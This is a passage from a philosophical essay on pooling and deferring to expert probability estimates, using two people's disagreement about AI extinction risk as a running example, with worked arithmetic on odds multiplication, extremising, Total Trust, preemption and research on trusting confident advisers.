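If Ruth and Tom have exactly the same evidence, multiplying is illegitimate. They differ only in how they read that evidence, so averaging is sensible whatever their prior was. If they had agreed, their agreement could still have counted for something. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists with the same data. Each is sure that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%, so each gives rain a probability of 55%. Because they judged the data separately, they can be 90% confident in the 60% figure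 after comparing notes, which raises their probability of rain to 58%. That probability could never exceed 60%, however many colleagues agreed with them.

Most experts have some evidence in common and some of their own. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if you think five such people are worth only three independent ones, you can raise each person's odds to the power of 3/5 before multiplying. They leave open how to work out the right power when opinions depend on each other in complicated ways. Still, the idea gives a rough picture of the cases between full overlap and none. If *k* is the number of independent bodies of evidence that a group's opinions are worth, then

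pooled odds = prior odds × (geometric mean of the odds ÷ prior odds)^*k*

With *k* = 1 the prior cancels out, leaving the geometric mean, and with two people and *k* = 2 this is the earlier formula. For Ruth's 90% and Tom's 10% it gives these results:

| Shared prior | Same evidence (*k* = 1) | Partly shared (*k* = 1.5) | Separate evidence (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
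| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

This does not show that extinction is nearly certain. Two AI safety researchers have probably read most of the same papers, which puts them near the left of the table, and they may never have shared a prior. But the same two opinions can justify any probability from 50% to 99.9%, depending on which row and column you are in. Finding that out matters far more than choosing between linear and geometric averages.

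### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a group's average away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. An average of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or 84%. People do this because forecasters often hold different information. If ten people each have a different reason to expect rain and each says 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them.

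*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the geometric mean of odds, which beat both the linear average and the median in the two large evaluations that its author knew of. When all the forecasters are on the same side of 50%, the geometric mean is a little more extreme than the linear average. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project went further and extremised its volunteers' average forecasts, which was part of how it won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that extremising helped ordinary teams a great deal but did much less for teams of superforecasters, generalists selected for their accurate records, who were already good at sharing what they knew. This is what you would expect if extremising works by compensating for unshared information.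 The tournament questions mostly had answers within a year or so, and success on them doesn't show how much to extremise forecasts of human extinction.

Extremising can push a forecast outside the range anybody thinks possible. Suppose two people draw a coin from an urn that contains some fair coins and some that land heads two-thirds of the time, and each gives heads 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. Easwaran and colleagues instead multiply the odds for which kind of coin it is, which gives a 63% chance of heads. Extremising also makes forecasts worse when forecasters are already overconfident.

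If you extremise an average forecast at all, you should push it away from the prior rather than away from 50%. For unlikely disasters, these can be opposite directions. Suppose this time that the two doctors have each seen a different test, and each has gone from 1% to 10% for separate reasons. Together they should be at 55%, but squaring the odds of their average, which pushes it away from 50%, gives 1.2%. Similarly, a panel of AI researchers who average 10% may contain many people who have each found their own reason for alarm, and extremising in the usual way would make the result look reassuring.

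### Forecasts of dates

Suppose expert A expects human-level AI in 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and expert B expects it in 2045, with a standard deviation of 15. If their forecasts are bell curves, A gives about two chances in three to the years from 2028 to 2032, and B gives the same to 2030 to 2060. (B's curve also puts some probability on years that have already passed, so a real forecast would be lopsided, but bell curves keep the arithmetic simple.)

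One way to combine the two forecasts is to weight each by its stated precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. A's precision is 1/4 and B's is 1/225, so A gets about 98% of the weight. The combined forecast is 2030.3, with a standard deviation just under 2 years. Multiplying the two curves together gives the same forecast, so precision weighting is the multiplicative rule applied to dates. The combined forecast gives human-level AI less than a one-in-a-million chance of arriving after 2040, although B thinks that more likely than not.

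Engineers can sensibly combine readings from two thermometers this way when they have measured how far off each one tends to be. With experts, the only error margins available are often the ones they state themselves. An overconfident expert therefore has the most influence on the result, and could gain even more by claiming a standard deviation of one year.

The alternative is an equal mixture, which is linear pooling applied to whole curves. You treat each expert's curve as equally likely to be the right one. The mean is 2037.5. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is the average of the two experts' variances plus the square of half the gap between their means: (4 + 225)/2 + 7.5² = 170.75. This gives a standard deviation of about 13 years. The chance of an arrival after 2040 is now 32%. Reporting this as "about 2037" would be misleading, though, because the mixture has a tall peak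 around 2030 and a long low hill around 2045. The five years from 2035 to 2040 contain the mean but get only 6% of the probability.

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends averaging probabilities when the forecasts come from models that can't both be true, such as one in which advanced AI grows out of today's methods and another in which it comes from emulated minds. Averaging therefore suits A and B if they disagree about how AI will be built.

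The 15-year gap is only weak evidence that A is overconfident, because 2030 is one standard deviation from B's best guess and B would not be very surprised if A were right. If A works at a lab and has seen results that B hasn't, A's narrow range may be justified, and an equal mixture would discard much of what A knows. If A has often given ranges this narrow and usually missed, you should widen A's range before combining the forecasts. Widening A's standard deviation to 8 years moves the precision-weighted forecast to 2033.3, with a standard deviation of 7 years.

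### Keeping both numbers

All these rules turn a disagreement into a single probability or a single curve. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a group's opinion need not be either. Elkin and Wheeler apply the same idea to peers, recommending that those who can't resolve their disagreement adopt an imprecise credence made up of all their opinions. Ruth and Tom would each hold the set containing 10% and 90%. In Elkin and Wheeler's own example, one forecaster gives rain in Riga 40% and another gives it 55%. Both should then be willing to pay less than 40 cents for a bet that returns €1 if it rains, and to sell that bet for more than 55 cents. At prices in between they can decline to trade.

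Their main argument is that averaging can destroy something the peers agree on. The two forecasters also give a biased coin different chances of landing heads, 20% and 60%, but they agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather, they get a 51% chance of rain if the coin lands heads and 45% if it lands tails. They should then pay to see the coin before forecasting rain, which is absurd. This is a good objection to linear pooling, but it has less force against the other rules, because Easwaran and colleagues prove that multiplication preserves this kind of agreement, and in this example geometric pooling does too.

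The main objection to ranges is that they often give too little guidance. Suppose a government should adopt an expensive safety rule if the chance of extinction is above 30%. If its range runs from 10% to 90%, it can't tell whether to adopt the rule. Baltag, Rafiee Rad and Smets (2019), in *Learning Probabilities*, make a similar complaint about people who keep open every possibility consistent with what they know. A very wide range can also make learning impossible. If it includes every probability between 0 and 1, some will always be so extreme that new evidence hardly shifts them, and the range stays as wide as before. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, list it among the standard problems for imprecise credences. Elkin himself concedes in his dissertation, *Imprecise probability in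 epistemology* (2017), that the approach has shortcomings when people reason from experience.

Ruth and Tom's range would respond more to evidence. Evidence that multiplied the odds by nine would change 10% to 50% and 90% to about 99%. But a range depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. One more expert at 0.01% would stretch theirs almost to zero, even if fifty others agreed with Ruth. A range accurately shows that experts disagree, but it is a poor guide to what most of them think.

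### What to ask an uncertain expert

Before Ruth chooses a rule, she should ask Tom what he thought before he studied AI risk and what changed his mind. From his answer, she would learn whether his 10% is evidence for or against her view, and she might also learn how good his judgement is. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts on a disease. Alice gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then both learn there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain it is mild, and Bob is still certain it is severe. Someone who hears only their current opinions might trust them equally, but someone who knows their earlier opinions will trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely.

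Ruth should also ask Tom what evidence he has that she hasn't seen. If he can describe it, she can judge it directly instead of guessing its strength from his probability.

She also needs to know whether Tom has already adjusted his 10% for other people's opinions. Easwaran and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose three people with separate evidence hold 80%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 90%. But if the two at 60% talk first, each goes up to 69%. If the third person then multiplies in both new opinions, the result is 95%, because each 60% opinion has been counted twice. Anyone pooling Geoffrey Hinton's opinion with those of the colleagues who influenced him should use his own view of over 50%, not his adjusted 10% to 20%.

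If Tom forecasts a date, Ruth should ask how often his past ranges have contained the true answer. If he can't say what probability he started from or what made him change it, she has no basis for multiplying. She would do better to average their probabilities, which at least can't make her more confident than both of them because of evidence that may not exist.

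## Can you defer to an expert who doubts their own judgement?

When someone knows far more than you do, it may be simpler to adopt their opinion than to pool it with your own. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines that your weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. You know nothing about forecasting hurricanes, so presumably you should also believe the chance is 30%.

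Human experts often doubt their own judgement. Tom, who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10%, might add that some of his colleagues may be better judges of it than he is. That would make him a modest expert, one who is not certain that their own opinions deserve deference. You can surely learn something from him, but the most obvious rule for deferring to experts fails when they are modest.

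### Reflection

The rule is called Reflection. Given that the expert's probability for a claim is *t*, yours should be *t* as well. If π stands for your probabilities and *P* for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, then

π(claim | *P*(claim) = *t*) = *t*

Roussos points out that this treats the expert as perfectly calibrated. No human expert is, but you may still do better by pretending that she is than by relying on your own guess.

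To see the problem, suppose you know that either Ruth or Tom is the better judge of AI risk, and you give each a 50% chance. Call whichever of them it is "the expert". You also know that each is 80% sure of being the better judge. That leaves two possible worlds:

| | Expert's probability for "Ruth is the better judge" | Expert's probability for "Tom is the better judge" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is the better judge | 80% | 20% |
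| Tom is the better judge | 20% | 80% |

Suppose you now learn that the expert is 80% confident that Ruth is the better judge. Under Reflection, you should be 80% confident of this too. But only Ruth has exactly that confidence in the claim, so the expert must be Ruth, and you should be certain that she is the better judge.

No choice of numbers avoids this. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that you can't obey Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. When you suppose that a particular person's opinions are the expert's, you are certain, under that supposition, that they are. Reflection requires your opinion to match that person's, but a modest expert isn't certain of this. So if deferring meant obeying Reflection, you could defer only to people you were sure had no doubts about their own expertise.

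### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Several philosophers, including Elga, repair the rule by imagining that the expert learns what you have learned. Under New Reflection, if you suppose that someone with particular opinions is the expert, you should adopt the opinions that person would have on learning that they were the expert. Ruth would then be certain that she was the better judge, so you should be certain of this too, which is the right answer.

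But you can obey New Reflection and still think that the expert's opinions are worse than useless. Suppose Ruth and Tom are both too humble. Each thinks there is only a 20% chance that they are the better judge and an 80% chance that the other is. Whichever of them is the expert gives the truth only 20%, while you give it 50% despite knowing nothing they don't. Dorst and colleagues call someone like this an anti-expert, because you know that their opinions lean away from the truth. New Reflection doesn't rule this out. If either of them learned that they were the better judge, they would be certain of it, so New Reflection gives the same advice as before. It restricts what you think about the opinions experts would have without their self-doubt, but hardly restricts what you think about their actual opinions.

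### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a rule called Total Trust. Given that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, yours should be at least *t*:

*E*<sub>π</sub>(*X* | *E*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here *X* is the quantity, *E*(*X*) is the expert's estimate of it, and the left-hand side is your estimate once you know that the expert's is at least *t*. The quantity might be next week's rainfall or the profit from a bet. It might also be the truth of a claim, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, in which case the estimate is a probability. Under the same rule, if the expert's estimate is at most *t*, yours should be too.

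In the first version of the example, Ruth and Tom each give themselves an 80% chance of being the better judge. If you learn that the expert gives Ruth at least 80%, you know that the expert is Ruth, so your probability that she is the better judge rises to 100%, which is at least 80%, as Total Trust requires. If you learn only that the expert gives her at least 20%, you stay at 50%, because that is true whichever of them is the expert, and 50% is also high enough. The same holds for Tom. With only two possible worlds, every other quantity is a rescaled version of either the claim that Ruth is the better judge or the claim that Tom is, so there is nothing more to check.

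The humble pair fail Total Trust. If you learn that the expert gives at least 80% to Ruth being the better judge, the expert must be Tom. Your probability that Ruth is the better judge should therefore fall to 0, but Total Trust requires it to be at least 80%.

Dorst, in *Evidence*, uses an example to explain why replacing "exactly" with "at least" solves the problem. You are sure that the expert is either you or a colleague called Imani. Imani is certain that it is her, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. If you learn that the expert's probability that Imani is the expert is exactly 50%, you can rule Imani out, because her probability is 100%. Your own probability that she is the expert therefore falls to 0. Learning that the expert's probability is *at least* 50% doesn't rule out 100% or any other higher figure, so it can't count against Imani in this way.

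The words "any quantity" matter too, because you can trust an expert about every individual claim and still disagree about the value of a bet. Dorst and colleagues describe a bet that pays 29 in one possible world and loses 3 in a second and 13 in a third. Your probabilities for the three worlds are 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert might hold any of three opinions, and on each of them would expect a profit of at least 0.3. You can therefore be sure that the expert would take a bet that you expect to lose money on. Yet you still trust the expert about every individual claim, in the sense that whenever you learn that the expert's probability for a claim is at least *t*, yours is at least *t* too.

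### Letting the expert decide

Total Trust is useful mainly because it is equivalent to a condition that is easier to judge. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when, for any decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. You choose to delegate before you hear the expert's opinion, and the expert acts on your goals.

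Suppose someone offers you either $50 or a ticket that pays $100 if Ruth is the better judge. If you choose yourself, you expect $50 either way. Now suppose the expert chooses for you, and Ruth and Tom each give themselves an 80% chance of being the better judge. If the expert is Ruth, she values the ticket at $80, takes it and wins you $100. If the expert is Tom, he values it at $20 and takes the $50. You can therefore expect $75. With the humble pair, Ruth would turn down a winning ticket for $50 and Tom would take a losing one, so you could expect only $25.

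Part of the proof generalises this example. If you don't totally trust an expert, then for some quantity and some threshold *t*, you would expect the quantity to be less than *t* even after learning that the expert estimated it at *t* or more. Someone could then offer a choice between a prize worth that quantity and a fixed payment just below *t*. The expert would sometimes choose the prize when you would expect the payment to be worth more, so you would do better to take the payment yourself.

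Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people always expect to score best by reporting what they really think. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. In the first version of the story, the expert is sure to score 0.04 on the question of who the better judge is, and you score 0.25. An expert from the humble pair would score 0.64.

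A version of another of their examples shows that a better expected Brier score is not enough by itself. Suppose a forecaster will give an event either 90% or 40%, and you think the two equally likely. You expect the event to happen 80% of the time when she says 90% and never when she says 40%, so your own probability is 40%. Her expected Brier score is 0.165 and yours is 0.24. But if she is offered a bet for you that costs $85 and pays $100 if the event happens, she will buy it whenever she is at 90%, and you will lose $5 on average each time. You would do better to turn the bet down yourself. She would be a good choice for most decisions, but not for all of them.

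Dorst and colleagues also work out what kind of self-doubt is compatible with Total Trust. Each possible expert's opinions must be a weighted average of the opinions they would hold if they learned that they were the expert and the actual opinions of the other people they think might be the expert. Your own opinions must also be a weighted average of the possible experts' opinions. When Ruth gives herself 80%, she meets the condition, because 80% is an average of the 100% she would give herself if she knew she was the expert and Tom's 20%, weighted three to one. When she gives herself 20%, she fails it, because any average of 100% and Tom's 80% is at least 80%.

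With two candidates, the condition is that the probabilities they give to being the expert themselves must add up to at least 100%. If Ruth gave herself 70% and Tom gave himself only 40%, you could still totally trust whichever of them was the expert, provided your own probability that Ruth was the expert was between 60% and 70%. So you can totally trust an expert who thinks that somebody else is probably the better judge.

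### Trusting an expert about some questions only

Real trust is limited to certain subjects, though so far we have assumed that you trust the expert about everything. As Dorst and colleagues put it, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. You can limit Total Trust to a domain by applying it only to quantities, such as tomorrow's rainfall, that the answers to certain questions would settle.

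Even with this change, you totally trust the forecaster about next week's rainfall exactly when you expect her estimate of it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. If you would let her make every decision that depends only on the weather, then you totally trust her about the weather. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the converse holds, but they don't prove it.

Limited trust also differs from Reflection when the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose a forecaster says the chance of rain is 100% on a quarter of days and 0% on another quarter, and is always right on those days. On the remaining days she says 60%, but you expect rain on only half of them. When she says 60%, you should therefore believe 50%, which breaks Reflection. If you have to choose before hearing the forecast whether to let her decide about umbrellas, you should still let her, because you lose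 less from her overconfidence on the 60% days than you gain from her accuracy on the others. If you can hear the forecast first, you should correct her 60% to 50% and decide for yourself.

Domain-limited trust is difficult to apply to whether AI will cause human extinction, because the question depends on many kinds of knowledge. Suppose Tom's 10% comes from a 50% chance that anyone builds an AI capable of it this century and a 20% chance of extinction if they do. Ruth's 90% comes from giving each step 95%. If she trusts Tom about technical progress but not about how governments and companies would react, she might adopt his 50% for the first step and keep her own 95% for the second. Her estimate would then fall to about 48%, rather than the 10% she would reach by deferring to him on both steps.

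### Should an expert's opinion replace your reasons?

Total Trust compares an expert's probabilities with the ones you had before you heard them. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to your own reasons once you have heard the expert. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief replaces your other reasons for and against the claim. She adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On the total evidence view, you add the expert's opinion to your reasons instead. (Kelly's view of the same name is about peers.) In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) calls expert testimony "a piece of evidence to be weighed with the other relevant evidence".

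The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and she will be right about 27 of them. If you back yourself in half of the disagreements, you will be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if you always adopt her answer. As long as you can't tell which disagreements she gets wrong, giving your own answer any weight makes you less accurate.

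Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. In Raz's original example, an investor has to decide whether to sell some shares, and putting off the decision amounts to not selling. With beliefs, you can also suspend judgement. If you do so whenever you and the expert disagree, you will believe something false only when you are both wrong, which is 3% of the time instead of 10%. But you will have true beliefs about only 63% of the questions instead of 90%.

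Using probabilities gives a better answer than either policy. When you and the expert agree, the chance that you are right is about 95%, and when you disagree, the chance that she is right is about 79%. Using those figures gives an average Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.090 for assigning 90% to every answer the expert gives. Suspending judgement, treated as a credence of 50%, does worse than both, with a score of about 0.114. Even a much weaker judge can therefore improve on an expert's opinion, but the improvement here is very small and depends on your mistakes being independent of hers.

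Keren has another objection to the track-record argument. In his example, Al knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to. Sue is the best guide he has, but that doesn't justify believing what she says. He also needs grounds for thinking she has good reasons for her view. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts of AI, because even the best available judge may be poor.

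Absurd advice is a problem for preemption. Suppose a doctor who has always advised you well tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. Lackey objects that if the doctor's opinion replaces all your own reasons, you seem to have no reasons left for thinking the advice is crazy. A defender of preemption can reply that you should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. Perhaps the chance that 4,000 pills an hour is the right dose is one in a billion, and the chance that a good doctor would give this instruction by mistake is one in 100,000. Then it is about 10,000 times more likely that she made a mistake than that she is right. I think this reply works, but it is a large concession to the total evidence view, because you use your own knowledge of medicine to decide whether to defer.

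You may also know something that the expert doesn't. Suppose your doctor thinks a drug has a 70% chance of working but doesn't know that you took it five years ago and it did nothing. In such cases, Elga advises treating the expert as a guru, which means adopting the opinion she would have if she knew what you know. Your evidence then counts, but she judges how much. The simplest way to find out what she would think is to tell her about your evidence.

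Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a total evidence view of AI systems that outperform human experts. On this view, a user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system probably hasn't considered. Otherwise the user should defer. These tests would work equally well for human experts. When an expert passes all of them, a supporter of preemption would give nearly the same advice.

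Preemption can also reduce understanding, which accuracy scores don't measure. A student who drops her own attempt at a proof because her professor has told her the answer may become more accurate but understand less. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all your reasons with the authority's belief has problematic results. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that you should neither always add an authority's reasons to your own nor always replace your own with them. That seems right, because preemption is a good way to save effort when an expert has already considered everything you know, but you need your own evidence to tell whether she has.

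### When the expert answers "I don't know"

Suppose you have read about your symptoms online and believe that a lump is harmless. You ask a specialist, who examines the scan and says she doesn't know. Zagzebski's principle is about an authority who has a belief, and the specialist has none for you to adopt. It is more natural to extend the principle so that her suspended judgement replaces your belief than to say, as a supporter of preemption could, that you may keep your own opinion. It would be strange if you had to abandon your belief when she disagreed with it but could keep it unchanged when she thought that nobody could tell from the scan. The track-record argument supports this extension if she is better than you at telling when the evidence is strong enough to settle a question.

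On the total evidence view, her answer is a reason to become less confident. How strong a reason it is depends on why she doesn't know, as with the detective's undecided colleague. This specialist has studied the scan and has probably considered everything on the websites you read, so you should give up most of your confidence. If she hadn't looked at the scan, even a supporter of preemption could let you keep your opinion, because someone who hasn't seen the evidence is not yet an authority on the question.

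You can't apply Reflection to "I don't know" unless you can turn it into a number. Total Trust is more flexible because it needs only a bound. Someone who totally trusts Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction within a decade should also put the chance at 10% or higher. An expert who says she has no idea how likely extinction is, but that the chance is certainly more than 1%, has also given her listeners a useful bound.

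Total Trust allows you to be confident even when the expert is unsure. Suppose you think there is an even chance that regulators have approved a new cancer drug, and you ask an oncologist. If they had approved it, she would have heard. If they hadn't, she might know that they had turned it down, or she might have no idea. So if she says "I don't know", you should conclude that they haven't approved it, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion herself and would put the chance at 50%. You can still totally trust her, because before you asked, you expected her opinion to be at least as accurate as yours. Her uncertainty is strong evidence because you know she would have been certain if the drug had been approved. With extinction from AI, it is much harder to say what an expert would have noticed if the danger were real.

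### What this means for Ruth and Tom

Ruth can defer to Tom despite his self-doubt, but she needs to know whether his 10% already includes it. Suppose his own reasoning gives 5%, but he thinks there is a 20% chance that his more worried colleagues, who say 30%, are better judges. The weighted average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If Ruth then gives his 10% less weight because he admits he might be wrong, she counts the same doubt twice.

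But her own doubts about him can keep her from moving all the way to his 10%. If she is 80% sure that he is the better judge and has considered all her evidence, and would otherwise stay at 90%, a weighted average takes her to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. This assumes that hearing his 10% doesn't change her view of how good a judge he is.

The theorems behind Total Trust also assume a finite number of possibilities and experts with precise probabilities, so they don't directly apply to someone whose credence is a range. Letting an expert decide for you makes sense only if the expert would pursue your goals. Ruth might trust Tom's probabilities but still not want him to choose an AI policy if he cares less than she does about future generations.

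Above all, Ruth must expect Tom's opinions to follow the truth. However sure of himself he is, she needs some reason to think he would have given a higher figure if the danger were greater.

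## Does admitting ignorance show that an expert can be trusted?

Ruth can't check directly whether Tom's opinions follow the truth, so she has to look for signs. One possible sign is that he admits when he doesn't know something. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates decides that he is slightly wiser than another man because, although neither of them knows anything worthwhile, only the other man thinks he does. Philosophers have asked whether people should trust those who admit ignorance, and psychologists have found that people often don't.

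### The Humility Heuristic

Skipper, in *The Humility Heuristic*, defends a rule of thumb: "people worth trusting admit to what they don't know". Suppose an adviser tells you that a claim *p* is true. Under the rule, her word is better evidence for *p* if she also admits that she doesn't know whether some other claim, *q*, is true. If T*p* stands for her assertion of *p* and H*q* for her admission about *q*, then

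P(*p* | T*p* & H*q*) > P(*p* | T*p*)

The admission should make you at least slightly more confident in *p*, though the inequality doesn't determine how much. Each additional admission should raise your confidence a little further.

In Skipper's main example, you are a reporter questioning the foreign minister at a press conference. You ask whether Country X has weapons of mass destruction, and she replies that the government doesn't know enough to answer. You then ask whether a certain policy would have a certain effect, and she says that it would. A minister who was lying or bluffing would probably have answered both questions. Her admission about the weapons therefore makes it less likely that she would have said "yes" about the policy if the truth were "no".

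Skipper proves that the inequality holds whenever three conditions are met. The most important is that, if *p* is false, you should think the adviser less likely to assert *p* once you know she has admitted ignorance about *q*. The admission must also not be evidence against *p*, and it must not make her less likely overall to assert *p*.

This invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all ministers are honest and half are bluffers, and the policy has an even chance of working. An honest minister knows the answer to any given question 60% of the time and otherwise admits that she doesn't. A bluffer always says that the policy will work. If a minister tells you the policy will work, your probability that it will should rise from 50% to 62%. But suppose bluffers admit ignorance about the weapons only 10% of the time, compared with 40% for honest ministers. A minister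 who has admitted ignorance about the weapons is then 80% likely to be honest, and if she says the policy will work, your probability that it will should rise to 77%.

The third condition fails in this example, because honest ministers say "yes" less often than bluffers do. The inequality still holds because the admission makes a false "yes" 60% less likely and a true one only 15% less likely. Skipper acknowledges that people who admit ignorance may be more reluctant to assert anything, but argues that this doesn't harm the heuristic.

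Other exceptions are more serious. A friend who prides himself on his knowledge of 19th-century technology may happily admit that he can't name the president of Switzerland, but still lie about who invented the light bulb. A pupil whose French teacher asks him to translate a sentence may have to admit that he can't. Admitting ignorance can also give others reason to doubt what the speaker does claim. If a man tells you that his wife has just won a promotion but doesn't know what her new job is, you might wonder whether she was promoted, since she would probably have told him what it was. Skipper thinks you should also suspect that someone is confused or insincere if he tells you that Paris is the capital of France but admits not knowing the capital of Italy, when you expected him to know both or neither.

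Admitting ignorance in one field can make an expert more credible in another. When a physics professor admits that she doesn't know whether the universe is flat or curved, you have a little more reason to believe what she tells you about child development, though probably not much. Knowing that an expert has declined to speak outside her field is more useful. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. An expert who has turned down chances to make claims like that deserves more trust when she does speak.

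### Doubt about the claim itself

Skipper doesn't apply the heuristic when an expert hedges the claim you want to assess, and warns that doing so would produce many counterexamples. If a doctor says "I believe she's going to make it, but I might be wrong", you have less reason to expect the patient to recover than if the doctor had simply said "She's going to make it".

Admitting ignorance about one question can make an expert's confident claims about others more credible, but it doesn't support the claims the expert is unsure of. If Tom states flatly that a particular safety test is worthless, and admits that he has no idea when human-level AI will arrive, his admission gives Ruth some reason to believe him about the test. But if he says that AI probably won't cause extinction and that he is far from sure, his doubt gives her no extra reason to think that it won't. The heuristic could even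 favour Ruth. If she says that AI will cause extinction this century but admits that she can't say in which decade, her admission is a small reason to take her prediction of extinction more seriously.

Skipper mentions a similar argument about groups, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén. If cosmologists disagree about whether the universe is flat or curved, Dellsén thinks laypeople have more reason to trust what the cosmologists agree on, such as its age. But people often react the opposite way. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of research on health advice, describes an experiment in which reading that researchers disagreed about whether red meat causes cancer reduced people's trust in scientists.

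### Do people trust confident speakers?

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which described the research before it was published, both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

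The students should have preferred the calibrated adviser. Suppose both advisers are right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and one always claims to be 75% sure while the other claims 95%. The less confident adviser has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.19 against 0.23. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence even affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

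Still, if all you know about two strangers is that one sounds surer, and you have no reason to think either is bluffing, it is reasonable to lean towards the surer one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy are often correlated outside experiments like Price and Stone's, although the correlation can be weak. Price and Stone had deliberately removed that correlation from their experiment.

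### What happens when mistakes come to light

Confidence can make a speaker less credible when listeners discover an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. When the key witness made no apparent mistake, students found her more credible if she was absolutely sure of her testimony. When she got the time the thief left wrong by an hour and a half, they found her less credible if she had been confident than if she had been unsure.

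In a second study, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from later experiments that people assume a confident witness is accurate until they can compare the witness's confidence with their accuracy, and then judge the witness by how well the two match.

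This is close to what people should do. When a witness is wrong about something she claimed to be certain of, people have reason to give her certainty less weight, which they don't have if she warned them that she was unsure. But one error is weak evidence about calibration, since even someone who is right 95% of the time when she says "95%" will sometimes be wrong.

Sah and colleagues measured what people did with advice as well as what they thought of the adviser. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, also gave an estimate for each photograph. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average and unsure ones about 30%. Participants then learned the true weights for five photographs, on which their adviser had been either right every time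 or wrong every time. They gave these average credibility ratings, where higher is better:

| | Right on all five | Wrong on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unsure adviser | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Accuracy mattered most, and confidence helped only the advisers who were right. Confidence did not significantly affect how far participants moved their guesses towards the adviser's.

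The results changed when participants couldn't see who was right. In a second study of 377 people, those who received no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but 60% towards an unsure adviser's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. Others could get feedback by giving up one of the lottery tickets they earned for good guesses. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser.

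If you have no other information, it makes sense to give more weight to someone who claims to be 95% sure than to someone who claims to be 30% sure. It is more worrying that people failed to check, because the advisers with the most influence then faced the least scrutiny. People who listen to forecasts of human extinction are in much the same position as the group without feedback, and they can't buy feedback.

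### Unsure speakers and uncertain advice

People seem to object more to speakers who sound unsure of themselves than to uncertain forecasts. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. The main exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably".

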